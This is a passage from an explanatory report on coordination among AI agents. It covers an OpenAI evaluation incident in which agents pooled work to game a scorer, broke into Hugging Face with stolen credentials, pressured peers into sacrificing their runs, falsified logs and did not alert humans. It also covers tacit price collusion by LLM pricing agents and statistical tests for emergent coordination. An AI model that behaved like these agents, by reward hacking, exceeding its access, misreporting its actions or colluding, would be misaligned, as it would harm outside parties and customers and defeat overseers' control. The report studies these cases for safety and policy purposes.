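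At other times the rules had little effect. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes one agent's complaint on the board that another had ignored requests to pause and was blocking a queue the first agent relied on.

The agents also had no way to know who had written a message. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted public keys and the group had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

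The agents seem to have rarely made outright trades. Wijk and colleagues mention a few, including one in which two agents each agreed to run a program that might help the other with its task. Most agents simply gave away what they had, and few seemed to take without contributing. They needed little assurance of getting something back, because most shared the goal of finding a general way to pass impossible tasks and they gave up little by sharing information.

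### Recruiting agents to risk their own tasks

Some information was risky for an agent to collect, however. The agents were trying to find out what happened after one of them submitted its answer, but by then that agent had shut down. They were also trying to find out whether a crash would reset an agent's environment, but an agent that tested this might lose its own chance of finishing. An agent working alone could not run these tests and then use the results, but in a group, one agent could take the loss and report to the others. Wijk and colleagues call these tests "self-risking experiments".

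The coordinator often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter. The recruiter looked for agents with little budget left, which had the least to lose, and persuaded them to run an experiment before they ended. Many of these agents also considered themselves "poisoned", meaning they had already seen the flag obtained by cheating and expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next.

Recruiters used this belief to pressure them. One agent had promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it would lose no score because it was poisoned and that the result would save "hundreds", and added "please honor commit". The reluctant agent wrote in its reasoning that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, "yet continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have gone ahead.

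Some recruits were near the end of their runs, but one still had a very large budget left and objected that the experiment "forfeits our chance". Other agents told it to sacrifice its run, and it agreed, reasoning that its prospects were perhaps already close to zero. Wijk and colleagues found this case late in their work and couldn't establish what happened next.

The experiments achieved little relative to what the agents sacrificed. One agent volunteered to provoke a crash and said it would report back, but never did. Within about ten minutes, the others had declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. In the most successful experiment, a dozen or more agents offered files and fixes to a single recruit. After the recruit submitted its answer, the board received a little information about how the scoring ran. The agent that had first suggested this kind of experiment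 prepared one itself, but removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

In these experiments, agents used their own budgets to help separately budgeted runs, without transferring any budget. Suppose an agent with 5% of its budget left uses it on a question that matters to agents with 80% left. Its record would show that it stayed within its limit and failed its task. A rule against transferring budget wouldn't catch this, because the agent shares information. The founder's handover worked in the other direction, since an agent running short of budget passed its project to one with plenty. The limit on each run therefore no longer limited how long a project could last.

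The members' combined budgets let the group do things that no single member's budget would have allowed. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones alone. They add that this is hard to judge without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the days the researchers studied.

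### Why agents joined, and which refused

Wijk and colleagues had a model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label their apparent motives. The model could assign an agent more than one motive.

| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
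| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration without a definite plan | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Getting the program it had to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to benefit, and a minority joined because another agent had told them to. Helping others comes last in the table, but it appears often in the reasoning of agents that shared tools or volunteered for experiments. The investigators paraphrase one of these agents as noting that a program it was setting up "helps the board, but doesn't help me".

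The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which one concluded that it was allowed. One agent recognized that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In an example from OpenAI, an agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent, which had no more right to approve the attack than the first, then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and carried on.

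A few agents refused. One looked at the break-in on the board, called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. In one case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent used the veto rule to block this as social engineering, and the first complied.

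OpenAI cites such cases as evidence that some ethical limits still worked. Wijk and colleagues give them less weight, because ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. Of the 533 agents they counted as active on the board at the time, over 90% joined the attack, though some only briefly. In about 1,300 transcripts, they found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others raised the alarm on the message board.

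### How the attack ended and who noticed

OpenAI had at least three early warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the board again, and they advised that the evaluation could continue. After the outage on July 4, staff found signs of a serious break-in on the server and repaired the server. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling this last incident did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant.

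The attack had greatly weakened before anyone connected it to OpenAI. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including most of the leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16.

Unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems triggered an alarm on July 19. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation that day, and early on July 20 it disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Also on July 20, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face. The two companies found they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

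On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model in a separate evaluation found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the server. They did not need to exchange messages with the earlier agents to do this, so stopping all the earlier agents would not have been enough to end the pooling.

OpenAI normally uses a model to monitor the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not do so in these evaluations. When it tested its current monitors afterwards, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This seems plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about the board. A single run's record would have been enough to trigger an alert here, unlike in the shared-folder example, where tree A's record looked innocent.

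Measuring the group was much harder. Wijk and colleagues started their first visit to OpenAI with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the board. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover roughly 30% of the agents' activity, and they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. On the third visit they had about 1,300 and could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them. They then learned that a term they had thought referred to a phase of a large project was actually the coordinator's name.

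### OpenAI's explanation and the investigators'

OpenAI names four causes: the agents tried to score well by unintended means (reward hacking), kept going when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. The evidence that they kept going on such tasks is strong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

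OpenAI attributes the communication to training. It teaches its models to work in teams through an official tool, and believes the agents extended this habit to settings where they lacked it. In a training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Wijk and colleagues did not examine training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

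OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The table supports the second view only weakly, since nearly as many agents were looking for solutions or other agents' records as for the scorer. Wijk and colleagues also found the two motives hard to separate.

The two accounts also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified the record of some of its actions. All of these were small tests, and the researchers saw no agent succeed in changing older entries. Even small tests could mislead any method that relies on an agent's log to establish what it did.

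The investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days on seven questions agreed with the company, including one the company had added. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. These limits excluded the first notes in May, the break-in at OpenAI on July 19, and the company's safeguards and response. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) criticized OpenAI for this, citing a newspaper report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week.

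OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It let the investigators quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The message counts are less vulnerable to these problems than the findings on motives because the counts come from matching text patterns, although models wrote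 most of those patterns too.

### One principal behind every run

All the runs belonged to OpenAI, so neither episode shows coordination between agents of different principals. The agents in the July attack also had unusual advantages. Most were copies of one model, many had identical tasks, and they shared a server. They often understood messages that seem too short to make sense, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they had so much in common. Agents built by two different companies would probably find it harder to work together.

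Agents from different companies that pooled their work would also be harder to investigate. OpenAI could read the transcripts of all its runs and shut them all down, yet it took more than two months after the first note to stop the evaluation. If half the agents had belonged to another company, each company would have had only half the transcripts.

Adding up the budgets would not have revealed anything either, because the total was what OpenAI had chosen to spend on the evaluation. OpenAI had meant to limit contact between the runs, which no budget measured. Contact through the wiki didn't even require a shared server, because the pages were public. Another company's agent could have read the answers there without leaving a trace in OpenAI's records.

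## Pricing agents of competing sellers

Agents that set prices for competing shops are the best-studied case of tacit coordination between agents of different principals. They can coordinate without exchanging messages because each can read the others' prices. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, all worked for one principal and left tens of thousands of messages.

Most of the experiments use a similar simulated market, which economists call repeated Bertrand competition. A few sellers offer similar products. In each period, every seller posts a price without knowing what the others will choose, and customers buy from one of them or not at all. Everyone then sees the prices, and a new period begins. A seller that charges less than its rivals sells more but earns less on each sale.

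Researchers compare the agents' prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge to earn the most. In the usual version with two sellers, each unit costs the seller $1, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. The competitive price is above cost because some customers prefer one product even if it costs slightly more.

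The profit index measures where the sellers end up between these benchmarks:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Suppose each seller would earn $100 a day at the competitive price and $150 at the monopoly price, and actually earns $140. The index is (140 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.8, so the sellers earned 80% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. A negative index usually means that they charged less than the competitive price, but it can also mean that they charged so much that customers stayed away. The index is therefore hard to interpret without the price.

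### Why sellers hold a high price

High prices are hard to maintain because each seller can gain by undercutting. Suppose two sellers each earn $150 a day at the monopoly price. One cuts its price and earns $180 that day. The other cuts its price the next day, and from then on both earn the competitive $100. The first seller gains $30 once and loses $50 on every later day.

Whether this is worth it depends on how patient the seller is. Economists measure patience by a discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives tomorrow. The later losses are worth 50δ + 50δ² + 50δ³ + … = 50δ/(1 − δ), which is at least $30 if δ is at least 0.375. Write H for the daily profit from holding the high price, U for the profit on the day of an undercut and C for the competitive profit. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, show that two sellers can keep up the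 high price if, for both of them,

δ ≥ (U − H) / (U − C).

Here the threshold is 30/80 = 0.375. If the rival notices an undercut only half the time, it rises to 30 / (30 + 0.5 × 50), or about 0.55. The sellers don't have to promise each other anything, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that this theory shows which prices can last but doesn't predict which of them real agents will reach. Two perfectly patient sellers could also stay at the competitive price forever. Researchers therefore have to run the agents to find out which prices they reach.

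### From learning algorithms to language models

In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and co-authors simulated competing sellers that set prices with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns in each situation. The programs had no way to communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually return to the high price over several periods.

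Many economists doubted that pricing programs would learn to keep prices high in real markets, because the programs learned so slowly. Keppo and colleagues followed Calvano's rule and stopped training only once a program's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 270 years for that last stretch alone. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) also reviews work arguing that such programs may not have tried enough alternatives, in which case their high prices would not reflect a strategy.

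In a paper published in 2024, Stephanie Assad and co-authors studied pricing software in a real market, German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the rise came from how the two programs responded to each other, since a program that was simply better at pricing should have helped a station that adopted it alone.

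Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers asked the agents to maximize long-run profit, but did not give them the formula for customer demand, suggest cooperation or reveal that the competitor was a program.

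They ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other added that a lower price usually sells more. With both instructions, the agents charged more than the competitive price. With the first, the agents earned close to the monopoly profit. With the second, they charged $1.69 on average, for an index of about 0.55. A merchant choosing between these instructions would have little reason to expect this difference. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test of the first instruction with GPT-5.2, and the agents charged $1.79 on average, for an index of about 0.43.

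Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of retaliation. With the first instruction, if the competitor's price was 10 cents lower in one period, the agent's price was about 1 cent lower in the next, and the effect faded over several periods. With the second instruction, the agent's price was only about 0.2 cents lower. Both responses are in the direction expected of retaliation, but they seem too small to deter undercutting by themselves.

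Their other test is more convincing. They reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged about 4 cents more than it had in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which may have affected the price. But they erased them in both versions, so this can't explain why the prices moved in opposite directions.

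### Differences between agents

Both agents in these experiments usually ran on the same model with the same instructions. Real competitors will probably use different models and instructions, and researchers disagree about whether this will keep prices down.

Keppo and colleagues argue that it often will. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and ran each combination of sellers ten times for up to 1,000 periods. A "patient" agent had a discount factor of 0.95, and a "myopic" one had a factor of 0, so it was supposed to care only about the current period.

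| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | $1.47 | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | $1.47 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | $1.47 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program, no longer learning | $1.51 | $1.47 | 2% |
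| Patient agent and a Q-learning program, still learning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 8% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | $1.47 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Differences in patience, data or algorithm lowered the price substantially, while a difference in model size had little effect. In the market with two model sizes, the larger model held a steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually came to follow it.

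The results here for three to five sellers differ from the paper's because they use a separate competitive price for each number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues measured prices in every market against the two-seller competitive price of $1.47, and reported increases of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers. But the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The same demand formula gives $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Against these prices, four sellers charged about as large a premium as two did, and three charged the full monopoly price.

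Coordination became harder with more sellers. With two sellers, the agents took 195 periods on average to settle on similar prices. With four they took 542, and with five they never settled. Prices rose about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level with two sellers, but only about two-fifths of the way with four. The experiment doesn't show, however, that adding a fifth seller brings prices down to the competitive level.

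The claim that Q-learning programs disrupt collusion entirely has a similar problem. Keppo and colleagues base it on the fact that prices never settled, but customers pay more whenever prices are above the competitive level, even if those prices are unstable. With the program that was still learning, the lowest price in the final period averaged 8% above the competitive level. That is slightly more than in the market where one agent couldn't see its rival's prices, even though prices in that market did settle.

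The choice of model also mattered more than some of the differences between the agents. In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged $2.31. The price again fell when the agents differed, to $2.00 when one was myopic and to $2.09 when one couldn't see its rival's prices, but it stayed above the monopoly price of $1.92.

Lee tested diversity more directly by mixing models from four companies. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 periods, each using the cheapest model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

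| Market | Average profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 |
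| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 |

The mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one seller of each kind came closest to competition. Lee treats this result as significant (p = 0.017), but it is not significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested (p = 0.12). Which models were present seems to matter more than how many there were. The GPT markets also show the weakness of the profit index, since they had the lowest index of all even though their customers paid the most.

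The Gemini agents always opened at $3.00 and the Claude agents at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped falling. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, the Gemini agents cut their own prices only 22% of the time and the Claude agents 18%. This doesn't fit the theory of retaliation well. A seller in this market that cut its price to $1.50 while the others stayed at the monopoly price would earn about 70% more in that period, often without being punished. The agents may have expected retaliation that would not have come. They may also just have stopped trying new prices, an objection economists had raised to the Q-learning results.

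Other experiments support Lee's view that diversity alone is weak protection. When Fish and colleagues gave one GPT-4 agent the first instruction and the other the second, both still charged more than the competitive price. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors that mainly tested an outside enforcement system. In that study, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

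Bichler and colleagues found that how a seller sets up its agent can also decide whether prices stay high. They used a harsher market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that read the raw price history and chose one price each period kept prices high when they competed with each other. When agents instead received a summary every 25 periods and gave a probability for each possible price, prices drifted toward the competitive level. In some markets where the agents had different set-ups, one agent kept its price high and the other stayed just below it, so both charged well above cost.

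Whether an agent can respond to its rival's prices, and has a reason to, would explain most of these results. An agent can't respond to prices it can't see, and it has no reason to avoid cutting its own price if it ignores the future. Models from different companies can all see the same prices and decide not to change their own. The number of AI companies that supply a market's pricing agents is therefore a poor guide to how competitive its prices will be.

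The size of the difference matters too. Fish and colleagues told both agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price stayed at $1.69. Keppo and colleagues got their effect by telling one agent to ignore the future, an instruction few firms would give their pricing agent.

### One set of instructions for both sellers

Sellers may also become more alike over time, because software can now rewrite an agent's instructions to improve its results. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested this with two sellers that shared one set of strategic advice. After each round, another model read both sellers' complete records and revised the advice to raise their profits. Tian told this model not to turn the advice into a secret channel between the sellers.

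After three rounds, the agents' total profit had not changed significantly, but their prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level (p = 0.03). The advice was to keep a stable discount relative to the rival and avoid identical prices, and it also worked in markets the optimizer had not used. The agents already charged high prices without the advice, so it did not turn a competitive market into a collusive one.

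The two sellers were less independent than those in the other experiments, because one optimizer saw both sellers' records and wrote for both. Rival shops that subscribe to the same self-improving pricing service could be in the same position without contacting each other. The service would connect their otherwise separate delegation trees.

### What the agents write

An investigator might hope to find collusion by reading the explanations that language models give for their decisions. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this on nine models. In the markets with two sellers, they used a separate model to list the causal links that each agent mentioned in its reasoning, such as a rival's price affecting its own. They then tested which of these links appeared in the actual prices, sales and profits, and scored the match from 0 to 1.

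GPT-5 had the highest score for accurate reasoning, 0.94, and a profit index of 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit index, 0.98, and a reasoning score of only 0.68. Across the nine models, there was no clear relation between accurate reasoning and collusion. An auditor who checked only whether agents described their own behavior accurately would have had no reason to suspect GPT-5. When a third seller joined, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still charged more than the competitive price, though their profit indexes fell to 0.27 and 0.36.

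Lee and Park conclude that monitoring an agent's reasoning can't be the only safeguard. Their results suggest that it can still detect some collusion, although their subtitle says it "cannot detect" collusion. When they compared the agents' stated intentions with the prices the agents set, the Claude models had openly written that they meant to cooperate. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could identify the coordination from this reasoning alone.

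However, a search for suspicious words would be unreliable. In Lee's experiment, words such as "collude" appeared in 34% of the DeepSeek agents' notes, 23% of the Gemini agents', 21% of the Claude agents' and 0.1% of the GPT agents'. Yet half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended up near the competitive price, so the search would have flagged many competitive markets. It would also have missed the GPT agents' market, where customers paid the most.

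Asking a model beforehand doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no.

Agents that can send messages sometimes propose price-fixing outright. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, several agents (usually four) each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They can see each other's prices and email each other. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails from 20 such simulations with 13 models. They classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly because of false statements. About a fifth of the misaligned emails, or roughly 70, involved collusion.

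In one of them, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a competitor running on Gemini 3 Pro to say that it and two others had been discussing prices. It suggested $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share its supplier contacts. The agents' instructions had not mentioned collusion. An email like this is easy to find in a log. Li and colleagues did not count an agent that raised or matched a price on its own initiative, so their figures leave out the silent coordination seen in the pricing experiments.

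### Every budget stays intact

Per-tree limits don't prevent agents from coordinating on high prices, because a high price doesn't use up a seller's budget. Suppose trees A and B run competing shops, and each root grant allows $500 for stock and any price between $1 and $5. Both agents charge $1.80 when the competitive price is $1.47. Neither has overspent or exceeded its permissions, but customers pay 33 cents more per unit.

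The sellers may even spend less than they would under competition. In Lee's market, each seller sells 22% fewer units at the monopoly price than at the competitive price, so it needs less stock, but it earns almost two and a half times as much. Each seller's ledger would show a business that is doing well, and combining the ledgers would not reveal the harm, because it falls on customers, whose money is in neither budget.

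A ceiling on each agent's prices could prevent the harm, but whoever set it would have to know the competitive price and adjust the ceiling whenever costs or demand changed. A ceiling that is too high does nothing, and an honest seller can't cover a rise in its costs if the ceiling is too low.

The owners also have little reason to look for the problem. OpenAI wanted its agents to stop pooling their work, and it could shut them down. Here, by contrast, each owner earns $140 instead of $100 and may not know why. Customers and competition authorities have reason to object, but they see the prices and not the agents' instructions or records.

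### Competition law and coordination without an agreement

Whether competing sellers have broken competition law depends mostly on whether they made an agreement. The main rules are Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Li and colleagues explain that competitors who agree to fix retail prices or divide up customers break these rules even if they never carry out the plan. A seller that raises or matches a price on its own initiative is competing in the ordinary way.

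If the vending-machine agents had worked for real firms, an accepted offer to align prices would look like the kind of agreement the law forbids. A case is much harder to prosecute when two agents settle at $1.80 by watching each other's prices, though their customers pay no less. The agents' owners may have acted in good faith, since an ordinary instruction to maximize profit can be enough to produce such prices. For this reason, Bichler and colleagues avoid calling them collusion. They can still be collusion in this report's broader sense if they defeat the rules' purpose of protecting customers.

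American officials have recently taken more interest in the problem. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official who warned in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". In May 2026, according to Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the same department said that a company can't claim to take compliance seriously "if no one understands how its pricing technology actually works". Such statements put pressure on firms to examine their agents, but they don't change what counts as an agreement. Firms may also struggle to meet Glad's standard when a harmless-looking change of wording can move prices as much as it did in the GPT-4 experiment.

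The main enforcement step in these sources is the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The proposed judgment, published in 2026, restricts the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. With a shared supplier like RealPage, the authorities have something to act on besides prices. Fish and colleagues also cite a law firm's advice that a company should be wary of adopting pricing software on the understanding that its competitors use it too. Both points would apply to a service like the optimizer in Tian's experiment, which read both sellers' private records.

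Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for the RealPage settlement, because prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. The comparison is loose because the settlement concerns nonpublic data, while the experiment hid the kind of prices that shops normally display. A rule like the settlement's would not cover independent agents that read only public prices, and hiding those prices would also make it harder for customers to find the cheapest seller.

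It is also unclear who should be penalized. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents tended to raise the price, but the DeepSeek and Claude agents earned more because they charged a few cents less. A rule against leading price increases would punish the Gemini agents' owners but not the sellers that profited most.

Authorities could instead require sellers to instruct their agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged only $1.04, barely above cost. But in the study by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, prohibiting collusion in the instructions did not reduce it. Sellers also have little reason to add an instruction that eliminates their profit, and it would be hard for an outsider to check whether they had.

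A marketplace that hosts all the sellers is better placed to act, because it can see every price and decide which offers customers see first. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest showed in 2023 that a platform can destabilize collusion between pricing algorithms by steering customers toward cheaper sellers. They tested this on Q-learning programs, so it is not known whether it would also work on language models. Steering requires no proof of an agreement and no access to the agents' reasoning, but the platform must want lower prices.

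## Measuring coordination from actions: a guessing game and a task-sharing test

Researchers who study pricing agents can calculate the competitive price in advance and measure how far above it the agents' prices end up. Most shared work has no such reference point. If the agents also leave no messages, or misleading ones, an investigator has to look for coordination in their actions. In a guessing game from 2025, researchers searched for statistical patterns in a group's moves. A task-sharing test from 2026 measures how much a group loses when two members can talk privately.

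### Ten agents and a hidden total

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a game that other researchers had designed for people. A program picks a secret number. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the ten numbers add up to the secret one. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

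Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to a secret number, 67. An agent playing alone would do well to guess the midpoint of the range still open, but if all ten do this, their guesses rise and fall together. Ten 6s make 60, which is too low, and ten 7s make 70, which is too high. The group can reach 67 if seven agents say 7 and three say 6, but no one can tell them who should say which.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents got the rules and advice to guess midpoints. In the second, each agent also got a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents got characters and were told to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

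### Redundancy and synergy

To compare the groups, Riedl used information decomposition, which splits up what two sources reveal about an outcome. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For two agents' actions X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y,

information in both together = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

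Redundant information is available from either agent alone. If two agents always make the same guess, seeing the second guess adds nothing. Synergistic information is available only from both agents together. For example, suppose two agents each toss a fair coin and the outcome is whether the coins match. Seeing both coins gives one bit of information about the outcome, and all of it is synergistic because neither coin alone gives any.

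The firm's $800 rule gives a less extreme case. Suppose tree A orders either $450 of equipment or nothing, tree B orders either $400 or nothing, and each choice is an independent coin toss. The total passes $800 only if both trees order. Seeing both choices settles whether it does, which provides 0.81 bits of information, while seeing one choice provides 0.31 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through the same arithmetic for a logic gate and get a synergy of 0.31 bits. They also describe a simpler rule that takes the smaller of the two individual amounts as the redundancy, which gives a synergy of 0.5 bits. The amount of synergy therefore depends on how redundancy is defined.

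The two trees in this example are independent. The synergy comes from the rule that adds up their orders, so finding synergy about an outcome doesn't show that the agents coordinated. An investigator also has to check whether the agents' actions depend on one another over time, and whether uncoordinated agents would have produced the same pattern.

### Comparing the groups with shuffled data

Riedl used three main tests, all of which look one round ahead:

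- The pair test measures how much two agents' current guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses, beyond what either reveals alone.
- The whole-group test takes the information that the group's current error gives about its next error and subtracts what each agent's guess gives separately. A positive result suggests synergy. A negative one is inconclusive, because the test can subtract the same redundant information up to ten times.
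- The triple test measures how much three agents' guesses reveal about the group's next error, and whether the third agent adds anything to the best pair.

Short games can produce such patterns by chance, so Riedl reduced each guess to "high" or "low" and repeated the calculations on shuffled data. One shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps every round's total but removes any lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing low. Another shuffle rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which destroys the order of play.

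According to the paper's appendix, the second shuffle reorders the rounds in the same way for every agent, so guesses from the same round stay together. If a group scores higher than it does after this shuffle, its past behavior helps predict its future behavior. But the same would be true of agents that all react to the same "too high" without taking account of each other. Riedl therefore added a stricter baseline of simulated agents that always guess the midpoint. Subtracting their behavior from the real agents' leaves what the shared feedback doesn't explain.

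| Result | Plain | Characters | Characters, told to think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that passed the pair test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Did three agents' guesses predict the group's next error? | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Pair test with three levels of guess, steady trends removed | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.99 |
| Pair test with three levels of guess, midpoint strategy removed | p = 0.999 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.025 |

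The agents told to think about others passed the basic pair test least often, but they were the only ones whose guesses predicted how far off the group would be next. Riedl concludes that these agents had taken on steadier roles and aligned better with the common goal. In the triple test, the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair, so the alignment was mostly redundant. One agent in this condition explained that "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely" if someone else guessed 9 or 10.

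The last two rows of the table cover the same games but show opposite results. Riedl prefers the midpoint baseline, which seems right, because it represents agents that follow the feedback without coordinating. But the evidence from it is weak. The p-value rises from 0.025 to 0.075 after correcting for the three conditions tested. The groups told to think about others also did not win significantly more often than the rest. Across all the games, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014).

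These tests are also much better at comparing conditions than at judging one group, which is all an investigator with the records of one incident has. In the whole-group test, the combined result for all 600 groups was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of the groups passed individually, fewer than the about 5% expected by chance at a 5% threshold.

Riedl repeated the game with four other models. Groups of the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, won at most 14% of their games and mostly swung between too high and too low. The three larger models won between 51% and 75%, depending on the condition. One of them, Qwen3, got stuck reasoning about what the others might be doing until Riedl added an instruction to repeat its last guess whenever it started reconsidering.

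### Should claims of emergence need such a test?

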